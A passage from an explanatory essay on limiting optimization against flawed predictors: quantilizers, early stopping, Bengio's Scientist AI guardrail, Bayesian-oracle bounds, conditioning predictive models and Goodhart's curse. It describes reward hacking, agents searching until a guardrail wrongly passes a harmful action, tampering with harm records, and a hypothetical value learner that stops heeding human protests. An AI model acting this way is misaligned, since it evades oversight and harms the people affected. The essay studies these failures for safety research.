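Caution during offline training can also cause trouble later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models trained to reason, first on fixed data and then on new feedback. It reports that keeping a model close to its reference policy in the first stage can make reward hacking worse in the second, although developers usually assume it makes the second stage safer. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several policies with different levels of caution and chooses among them according to the state once new data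 become available.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits the search instead of adjusting the estimates. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed it in a paper summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It then ranks these actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q.

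With D(a) for an action's probability under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most D(a)/q, because it discards some actions and scales up the rest. If C(a) ≥ 0 is the harm the action does, then

expected harm ≤ sum of C(a)D(a)/q = (1/q) × (expected harm under the trusted distribution).

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% therefore causes at most 100 times as much expected harm as sampling from the trusted distribution. This bound holds no matter how wrong the value estimates are, and the decision maker does not need to know which actions are harmful.

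Suppose estimated values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 but omit a rare side effect whose average harm under the trusted distribution is 0.001. The table shows the guarantees for different quantilizers.

| Share of actions sampled (q) | Average estimated value | Most expected harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.450 | 0.001 | 0.449 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 0.010 | 0.845 |
| 5% | 0.878 | 0.020 | 0.858 |
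| 1% | 0.896 | 0.100 | 0.796 |
| 0.1% | 0.900 | 1.000 | −0.100 |

A quantilizer loses very little when many actions are nearly as good as the best, but it does badly when good actions are rare. If only one action in a million solves a problem, sampling from the top 1% finds it one time in 10,000. To find it half the time, q would have to be two in a million, and the expected harm could then be 500,000 times as large as with no cutoff.

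Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the most important result, because it applies when someone has a policy known to be safe but knows nothing else about the possible harm. A KL penalty gives no such limit. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats made an extreme kind of answer ten million times as common. A quantilizer with q = 1% could make it at most 100 times as common.

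Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its probability, and therefore the expected harm, rises at most n-fold. One variant, soft best-of-n, chooses randomly among the samples, favouring those with high scores. In simulated robot control with 75 candidate actions, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that this helped only modestly and that the best setting depended on the kind of error in the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose another variant that provably removes reward hacking when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons.

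The quantilizer's guarantee fails if unmeasured benefits can offset unmeasured harms in the trusted average. Suppose half of a person's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1. The average is zero, but the top 10% by estimated value may all be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee needs an upper limit on unmeasured benefits. If neither unmeasured benefits nor unmeasured harms are limited, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

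Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing each one. In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean over and fall. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring recordings, and they did better than reinforcement learning in all three games. Compared with imitating all the recordings, imitating the top 1% helped a lot in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one to which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the networks only approximate a true quantilizer, so they may fall short of its guarantee.

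Many small decisions can also add up to a large departure from trusted behaviour. Quantilizing each of ten decisions separately with q = 10% could multiply harm by up to ten billion. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to whole policies and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The trusted distribution is also hard to obtain. A very accurate model of a person may predict one action with near certainty, which leaves almost nothing to choose from. Training a quantilizer in practice is still an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought.

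### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Another way to limit the search is to stop training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop if a proxy reward differs from the true one. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so every reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. The angle θ between the directions for the proxy and true rewards measures how much the two rewards differ.

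Training starts in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, is less than 90°. But the possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and when training reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it. If it then moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. If φ + θ is more than 90°, the true reward may fall while the proxy is still rising.

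Moving at an angle φ raises the proxy at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times that rate. This threshold is half the fastest rate if θ is 30° and about 17% of it if θ is 10°. With this rule, the true reward cannot fall during training. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the rule also picks the policy on the training path with the best worst-case reward.

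Karwowski and colleagues also give a bound on regret. With both rewards scaled to length 1, it is

regret ≤ D − d cos θ,

where D is the largest distance between any two policies and d is the distance from the starting policy to the final one. The starting policy's regret is at most D, and each unit of movement in the proxy's direction raises the true reward by cos θ. This reasoning applies only until training first reaches a side of the region, since the gain can be smaller after a turn. The bound is also loose. With D = 10, d = 8 and θ = 30°, it allows a regret of 3.1, and even a perfect proxy would leave 2.

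In tests on small simulated environments, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of cases under ordinary training. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurred because the rule guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle θ, even though most of them would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

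The guarantee also requires knowing an upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. The rule best suits cases where avoiding a fall in the true reward matters more than getting the highest reward.

### Collecting data where the policy goes

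An agent can learn from its mistakes if it can safely try the actions it overrates. In the earlier example with a million actions, one of which was worthless but had the highest rating, a single trial would reveal the error, so the agent would have a regret of 0.9 once and none afterwards. With a thousand overrated actions, it might need up to a thousand bad trials, even if each trial fully corrected the rating of the action it tested. That many bad trials are acceptable in a game, but not when one could kill someone.

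This process corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates, because an agent that underrates an action may never try it. So agents also need some exploration, or an expert who shows them better actions. In DAgger, a 2011 method, an expert labels the correct action in situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) combines new data with uncertainty limits. Its method stops a simulated run when the ensemble is too uncertain about one step or when too much uncertainty has built up over the run. This allows longer plans than shortening every horizon would. The region where the agent can use the model grows as data accumulate.

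In one experiment, a small unicycle robot learned to race. The robot collected data with its current policy, then a computer retrained the ensemble and trained the policy on many simulated runs before the robot tried it again. After a total of 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a controller that planned with a conventional model.

Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe a way to reduce failures while collecting data. A second learned policy replaces a dangerous action with the closest action predicted to avoid both failures and uncertain states. This reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the average amount of failure. But it gives no rigorous guarantee, because it depends on the learned model to identify danger.

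### Repairing a dynamics model from human judgments

People can often recognize an impossible event even if they cannot demonstrate the right action. In RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask people which of two transitions generated by the model is more physically plausible. They then train the dynamics model on the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the model's log-probability for each transition in place of a reward. The question has to be about plausibility, because a person asked which route through a maze is better might choose the one that passes through a wall.

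RENEW repeats four steps:

1. Measure how much an ensemble of three models disagrees about each state.
2. Generate pairs of transitions, mostly from states where disagreement is high.
3. Collect judgments of which transition in each pair is more plausible.
4. Retrain the models on these judgments.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues first tried learning dynamics from comparisons alone, without choosing the states by disagreement. They needed about a million judgments to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer judgments. On mazes 10 squares wide, 1,600 judgments with RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the states were chosen at random. On mazes 20 squares wide, RENEW reached 94.9% and random choice 93.2%.

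Concentrating on uncertain states also helped preserve what the model had already learned. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 judgments about randomly chosen states increased the model's error by 14%, while RENEW reduced it by 32%. But random selection did better on two simple control tasks when each judgment compared two candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a noisier sign of error when states vary continuously.

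A program that knew the true dynamics, rather than a person, supplied every judgment in these experiments, so the results do not show how well the method handles human mistakes. The experiments measured prediction error but not how well policies performed. The repaired model of the 10-square mazes still got about one transition in 36 wrong, and a planner may favor exactly those transitions. RENEW finds errors through disagreement among its three models, so it may miss mistakes they all share.

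### Comparing the methods

| Method | What must be true | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | The lower bound holds for every action | Regret is at most the best action's value minus its lower bound | Good actions with little data |
| Ensemble penalty | The penalty covers the model's error everywhere | A lower bound on each policy's true reward | Training several models and tuning the penalty |
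| Quantilizer | The trusted distribution does little harm on average, and hidden benefits do not mask that harm | Expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted level | Exceptional actions that are rare in the trusted distribution |
| Early stopping | The angle between the proxy and the true reward is within a known limit | The true reward never falls during training | 10% to 44% of the reward, on average, in tests |
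| New data from the current policy | The agent can survive its mistakes and learn from them | At most one bad trial per overrated action, if one trial is enough to correct it | Bad trials, and good actions it never tries |
| RENEW | People can spot the model's errors, and disagreement shows where to look | Nothing proved | Many human judgments (1,600 for a small maze) |

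## Scientist AI: a predictor used as a guardrail and as an agent

Developers can also use a predictor of harm as a guardrail, which blocks any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an especially trustworthy predictor called Scientist AI. LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025, would first use it to check the actions of other AI systems and later turn the same predictor into an agent. The plan relies on Bengio's argument that if developers can make a predictor honest, they can also make it safe.

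### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the danger of current AI to goals that developers never chose. Models that learn to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effects on people. Scientist AI would avoid both kinds of training. The design has three stages:

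1. Software rewrites the training data as statements that are either true or false. Most text becomes a "communication act", such as "this person wrote on this date that the Earth is flat". Only measurements, program outputs, proofs and the like count as facts.
2. A neural network learns to estimate the posterior probability of any statement given others. To explain why someone made a claim, it must also assign a probability to the claim itself.
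3. Ordinary computer code, called the scaffold, turns these probabilities into answers and uses the guardrail to decide which answers to release.

The second stage is meant to separate what is true from what people say. For example, if many people write that the Earth is flat, a shared false belief may explain their claims better than a flat Earth would, given the rest of the data.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal may depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. Developers may not even choose the version of the network that performed best in use. This rules out the kind of selection that could lead the intensive-care predictor described earlier to its harmful 70% forecast. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared the resulting predictor to a climate model, whose forecasts stay the same whether or not people use them foolishly.

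Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its outputs depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects of its answers, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

### How the guardrail decides

Developers describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of H if the system releases it and the probability if the system withholds it. It then calculates

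logit Q(H if released) − logit Q(H if withheld),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the result reaches a threshold α, the system gives no answer.

With α = 0.1, an answer can raise the odds of harm by at most about 10%. The guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million, because the log odds would rise by 0.69, which exceeds α. But this requires the predictor to be accurate enough to distinguish those two probabilities, and, as the flood example showed, errors about such rare events barely affect an average loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, which should help.

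Small permitted increases in the log-odds of harm can also add up. If a hundred answers each add 0.09, together they multiply the odds by about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers must check or assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase within an acceptable limit.

### The safety bound

A real network will only approximate the posterior, so the main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, over the whole period of use, using it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than the acceptable limit.

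The argument sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialized and untrained. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem holds because the dangerous fraction of each band after training is at most C × R, and the overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how well one can argue that both C and R are small.

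The case for a small R is that some harms require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, over 100 critical turns of conversation each. To allow this, its guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

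Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, R could be enormously larger. For example, if 1% of the predictors in a band fail to recognize gradual manipulation at all, that one misunderstanding could lead each of them to make all 10,000 errors, and R would then be at least 1%. They concede in an appendix that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

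The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance if they were easier for the training algorithm to reach. The argument is plausible, but nobody can directly calculate C or R for a real network. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

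The paper also gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C. If a guardrail using the exact posterior is safe, the predictor eventually becomes safe too, because it approaches that posterior with enough computation. This result does not address the risk before training reaches that point.

### What the bound leaves out

Bengio and colleagues are explicit about the limits of their argument. It does not cover:

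- honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation
- hazards that the exact posterior would also miss, since the paper measures danger by the posterior and not by the truth
- adversarial queries, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system reads
- misuse by people
- agents built on the predictor, or several predictors that interact.

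They do expect some resistance to prompt injection, because the predictor would treat hidden instructions as something that somebody wrote and not as orders.

The accuracy argument has a related limit. If the network approaches the posterior on the queries it receives in use, unwarranted confidence becomes vanishingly rare on those queries. But after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual queries. How rare these are depends on the distribution of queries, and a search for actions changes that distribution.

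### What a search does to rare mistakes

Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If an agent proposes one harmful action, the guardrail almost certainly blocks it. If the agent proposes 10,000 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 1,000 harmful candidates the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. To keep it below 1% with 10,000 candidates, the guardrail could pass no more than about one harmful action in a million. An agent that intends no harm could still get a harmful action through if it looks for the quickest way to finish a task and tries one harmful shortcut after another until the guardrail accepts one.

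The guardrail's mistakes in the chatbot example are uncoordinated, which is the kind the paper sets aside, but a search can turn them into the pattern that the safety argument treats as almost impossible. Suppose that the guardrail passes 1% of harmful replies by mistake, and that the chatbot can propose 1,000 harmful replies at each turn. The chance that a harmful reply gets through at every one of the 10,000 turns is then about 65%, compared with 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ when the chatbot has one attempt per turn. The inequality C × R still holds, but R is no longer small, because most predictors with this error rate would allow the harm.

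Limiting the number of attempts would help, and so would more checks. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI guardrail as one layer of protection and suggests adding controls that are at least partly independent. If a second check missed one harmful action in 100, independently of the first, the 63% would fall to 1%, but it would stay at 63% if both checks missed the same actions.

### Tests of predictive guardrails on language models

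Guardrails that predict consequences already exist for AI agents, although they use ordinary language models as predictors. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four models on two sets of tasks, digital office work and chores in a simulated household. Before each action, a predictor forecast the consequences. If the forecast was bad enough, the guardrail blocked the action and the agent proposed another, which the guardrail also checked. By default, the same model served as agent and predictor. The table compares results without any predictions and with the guardrail.

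| Model | Safety score, office tasks | Completion score, office tasks | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four models safer on office tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. Using the guardrail took about six times as many tokens on office tasks and three times as many on household tasks. When the agents received the forecasts only as advice, the safety score on office tasks rose for two models and fell for the other two.

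Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts themselves, using seven models. Some missed many of the risky cases but were still accurate overall, because most actions are safe and a predictor can score well by getting those right. Risk forecasts also became less accurate further into the future. Deliberately corrupting the forecasts did not always remove the safety gains, so some of the benefit may have come from making the agent reconsider. The experiments show that a guardrail's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much safer it makes an agent, but they did not test Bengio's training method, which might produce a better predictor.

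### From guardrail to agent

Critics of Scientist AI have pointed out that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says he intends to do this himself. The scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the results to choose an action. This is the standard recipe, with a utility of 1 if both goals are met and 0 otherwise.

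Bengio also recognizes that if developers train a policy separately, and it is much smarter than the guardrail, it may find actions that the guardrail wrongly passes, as happens with jailbreaks. Because no neural network is perfect, he writes, "the scenario of a completely adversarial case is hopeless". He proposes training the policy and the guardrail together, as one network that answers two kinds of question and estimates how far to trust each answer. Developers would then keep the policy from optimizing hard where the guardrail is unsure.

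Bengio adds that the uncertainty estimates need no guarantee of their own. He expects a version of the argument for the predictor to apply to the agent, so that training would almost never produce an agent that achieves a harmful goal too difficult for a randomly initialized network. Bengio and colleagues do not show this in their paper on the predictor, and they leave safety cases for agents to future work. No paper giving the mathematics for the agentic version appears to have been published by early December. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under construction and intended as a guardrail for other AI.

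Training both parts together gives developers a way to limit the search, but LawZero first plans to guard agents that other companies have trained, where it would not have this option. Bengio says that such a guardrail would reduce the risks to some extent and so allow more time to develop the safer agent. The early versions may also lack the theoretical guarantee, which requires training a network from scratch. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch, but for large ones it would begin by adapting existing networks.

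The plan best meets the first of the four conditions for prediction to suffice, which is that the predictor answers the right question. The scaffold queries the predictor about what would happen if the system took an action, rather than what usually accompanies that action. If the data cannot settle this, as with the hospital records that left out severity, a correctly computed posterior should remain uncertain, provided that its prior allows for hidden causes.

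The definition of harm is harder to get right. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that the guardrail can work with an imperfect definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. However, an agent that searches for actions likely to meet a "safety goal" would subject that goal to the optimization pressure they describe.

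Bengio's reply mainly addresses the second condition, accuracy at the chosen action. Keeping the policy away from areas where predictions are uncertain is a form of pessimism, and it works only if the uncertainty estimates cover the errors that the search would find. If they flag 90% of the harmful actions that the guardrail would otherwise pass, the chance that at least one of 10,000 harmful candidates gets through falls from 63% to about 10%. With 100,000 harmful candidates, the chance rises back to 63%.

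Using one network for everything also makes shared errors more likely. If the network wrongly predicts with high confidence that a chemical is harmless, the policy may propose using it, the guardrail may allow it, and the uncertainty estimate may be low. A separately built guardrail might catch the mistake. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, made a similar point in favour of using Scientist AI as a guardrail, saying that even a less intelligent Scientist AI would be an independent judge of another company's agent.

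To address the third condition, that the expected value be practical to compute, the design uses a trained network that can estimate the probability of harm in a single step, without simulating millions of possible futures. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes a few relevant hypotheses, and the system averages over them. Both methods take much less computation than exact inference, but their errors are hard to measure when the harm is very rare.

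The fourth condition is a feasible search, and here the details matter a great deal. Bengio describes a policy that takes the action most likely to succeed, but also one that learns the probability of each action given that both goals are met. Sampling actions from that second distribution is a much gentler search. By Bayes' rule,

P(a given success) = P(a) × P(success given a) / P(success) ≤ P(a) / P(success),

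where P(a) is the action's probability under ordinary behaviour. If the predictor's estimates imply that ordinary behaviour succeeds half the time, no action can become more than twice as common, however wrong the individual estimates are. This is the same protection that a quantilizer gives, and it weakens in the same way when success is rare.

The LessWrong essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that its training method falls short in both practice and theory. The first criticism is too strong for a predictor that only answers people's questions, because no optimizer is then exploiting its errors. It is much more convincing for an agent that takes whichever action the predictor rates highest.

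### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), gives a guarantee that still holds when an agent searches over actions. It considers a set of theories of the world that fit the evidence equally well. One is correct, but nobody knows which. If an action is safe enough under the theory that predicts the most harm, it is also safe enough under the correct theory.

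In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the paper ranks them by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the guardrail threshold above.) Suppose there are three theories about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
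|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 1.2%, so a guardrail that used the average with a 5% limit would allow the action. With α = 0.05, only A and B are plausible, so the highest plausible estimate is 2% and the guardrail still allows the action. With α = 0.005, C is also plausible, so the highest plausible estimate rises to 90% and the guardrail blocks the action.

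The theorem states that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any plausible theory.

The reason is that, when the true theory generates the data, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If that doesn't happen, the true theory stays in the plausible set, so the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

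The inequality holds simultaneously for every action at every time, so an agent can search through ten billion candidates without making the bound more likely to fail. If a guardrail is instead right 9,999 times in 10,000, a larger search is more likely to include an action for which it is wrong.

This protection depends on strong assumptions. The true theory must have a prior probability above zero. In the earlier dose example, if every theory were a straight line, even the most cautious plausible one would fail to predict the sudden loss of benefit at the highest dose. The guardrail must also have the exact posterior and find the most cautious plausible theory, which is a difficult search. Finally, someone must supply data that are informative about harm.

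Those data can fit two theories equally well, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records it. More data won't separate the theories until the recording fails, for example because an agent has tampered with it. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until then. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

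Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten binary digits determined which features added to the arm's average reward. Individual rewards varied randomly around that average. If a single reward was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. A game also ended after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

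There were 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start. To guarantee the bound with 95% probability, α would have to be below about one in 20,000. When α was very small, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, its performance ranged from slightly worse to slightly better than that of a guardrail that used the average chance of harm. A realistic set of theories would be vastly larger, so guaranteeing the bound would require a much smaller α, and the guardrail would probably block even more actions.

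A separate test measured how often the bound held when the agent chose arms at random and nothing blocked it. For large α, the bound held much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. On actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

Another comparison used a guardrail that was given the true theory. When it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, the machine still exploded often. Correctly limiting each action's risk does not by itself limit the total risk. If an agent takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

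The paper lists several open problems, including how to prevent excessive caution and how to estimate the posterior efficiently. Letting a human mentor demonstrate safe behaviour might reduce the caution. Any practical version would also have to approximate the bound with a neural network, and an agent could again exploit the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

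## Other alignment proposals that rely on prediction

Scientist AI is one of several proposals for AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, that rely mainly on a predictor. The predictor may forecast camera images, human approval or how well a plan satisfies human values. If the system takes whichever action has the best forecast, all four conditions must hold for accurate prediction to be enough. The requirements are weaker if the system draws a single sample from the forecast or gives the forecast to a person, as long as nobody later adds a search for the best forecast.

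### Conditioning a predictor instead of planning with it

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor of observations made by a "camera", which is the whole process that turned events in the world into training text. Prompting the model amounts to asking what else the camera would record in a world where that prompt appeared.

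They begin with a warning about planning with such a predictor, from an earlier Alignment Research Center report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A model trained on camera footage may forecast perfectly what the cameras will show. But if a planner always takes the action predicted to make the most people happy, it may choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. In another example, a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the forecast is the same as if the diamond had stayed in its vault. The forecast is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the diamond is still there, and more footage from the same camera would not help.

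The earlier report aimed to extract the predictor's information about the diamond itself. Hubinger and colleagues agree that planning would probably require this, but they look for safe uses of the predictor that do not. They propose conditioning it on an observation, such as a researcher starting a project, and having it predict a later one, such as the project's results after a year. They believe this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

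People can condition the model only on observations, not on facts, and the model then infers whatever best explains those observations. If it is given a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area and has little other information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family. If it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there was an earthquake.

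Hubinger and colleagues worry most about cases where the best explanation for a text is that another AI, possibly a malicious one, wrote it. Suppose a model predicts that AI systems will write one in 1,000 future papers on a hard problem. If one in 100 of those papers solves the problem, but only one in a million human-written papers does, then AI systems write 91% of the papers that contain a solution. Asking the model for a solution therefore mostly produces predictions of what an AI would write. They propose choosing conditions that point to human authors.

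No procedure compares plans in this proposal, but conditioning on a rare outcome has some of the same effect. As with actions sampled on the condition that they succeed, the rarer the condition is, the more common harmful texts can become among those that meet it. Conditioning can also take many attempts. A prompt can easily set the earlier text, but someone who wants a paper that later wins a prize may have to generate papers until one is followed by a prize. If the chance is one in a million, this takes a million attempts on average.

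Hubinger and colleagues also count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way to condition a model. If the reward comes from a learned reward model, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. They acknowledge that they assume a lot. They write that if all anyone knows about a model is that it was trained on a prediction task, nobody can safely do anything with it.

### Predicting what people would approve of

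An agent could instead choose actions by predicting how people would rate them. Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano notes that the chosen action may not be optimal, because an action can have consequences that Hugh would like but cannot foresee. For example, a brilliant chess move may look like a blunder to him.

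Christiano considers this kind of failure serious but manageable. He argues that if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, Arthur cannot use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans, but that experiments could fix this and it should not cause nasty surprises. This is a good answer when Hugh underrates good actions, but it does not cover actions that Hugh would overrate or whose ratings Arthur overestimates, and Arthur's rule favours both. The danger is small if Arthur has only a few possible actions, but much larger if an action can be any three-paragraph message.

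Asking what people would approve of in hindsight deals with the chess problem, because they would know how the game ended. A 2026 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would train a model to answer questions in general, then ask it which action people will later consider best. This needs no reward function, and the proposal argues that it is at least as safe as people making the same decisions without AI. The proposal assumes, more explicitly than most, that good prediction is enough.

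The argument does not account for how many plans people and the AI each consider. Say the best honest plan would get a hindsight rating of 0.9, but one plan in a million would mislead its judges so thoroughly that they would give it a 1. People who consider three plans will come across a misleading one about three times in a million. An AI that considers three million plans will find one 95% of the time. It will choose that plan even if it predicts every rating correctly, because the error, as with the diamond, is in the rating itself.

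The predictions would also be hard to make accurate, because the model would learn from questions whose answers people already know, and nobody knows how an untried action would have turned out. Asking directly for the best action also hides the search inside the prediction, because the model must somehow compare the alternatives to predict which one people will consider best.

### Learning human values

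A value learner infers what people value from what they do and say, then maximizes the expected satisfaction of those values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law to explain how this could go wrong. If V is people's true values and U is the AI's current estimate of them, searching for plans with a high U favours plans where U is higher than V, especially the kinds of plan the AI has learned least about.

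Yudkowsky argues that having the AI treat U as uncertain and keep learning would not correct a mistake the designers made in its formal definition of human values. He uses T for whatever that definition picks out. More data brings U closer to T but does not change T, so any gap between T and V remains.

Suppose the designers define human values in terms of some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure which values this definition specifies, so it treats human protests as evidence and stops when people object. Later it scans a brain in detail and learns that, under this definition, what people want most is heroin. It is now certain what the definition specifies, so it no longer treats protests as evidence and has no reason to stop. The AI's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the designers' mistake, but that uncertainty disappeared as the AI became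 more capable.

More caution might not solve this. If no evidence could reduce the AI's uncertainty about T, human protests could not either. And if the AI were cautious enough to guard against every possible mistake in the definition, it might never act. Its programmers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the AI's search would find any flaw in their list of such cases.

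Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out when the curse applies. If U and V have a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. But the relationship can also hold in only one direction. An AI that made people truly happy would increase the number of smiles, but one that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces.

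*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that most existing proposals would fail under enough optimization. One reader replied that people who optimize get less than they expect but still do better, on average, than people who don't. Another pointed out that the curse also applies to buying apples, so the question is whether it is strong enough to cause a catastrophe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that learning always leaves some error, so every trained system departs from its intended objective. It also argues that without a mathematical description of the gap, nobody can tell a harmless departure from one that strong optimization would make disastrous. The second point matters more, because regret can still be small if there is a known limit on the error at the chosen action.

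### Would a good scientist correct for the curse?

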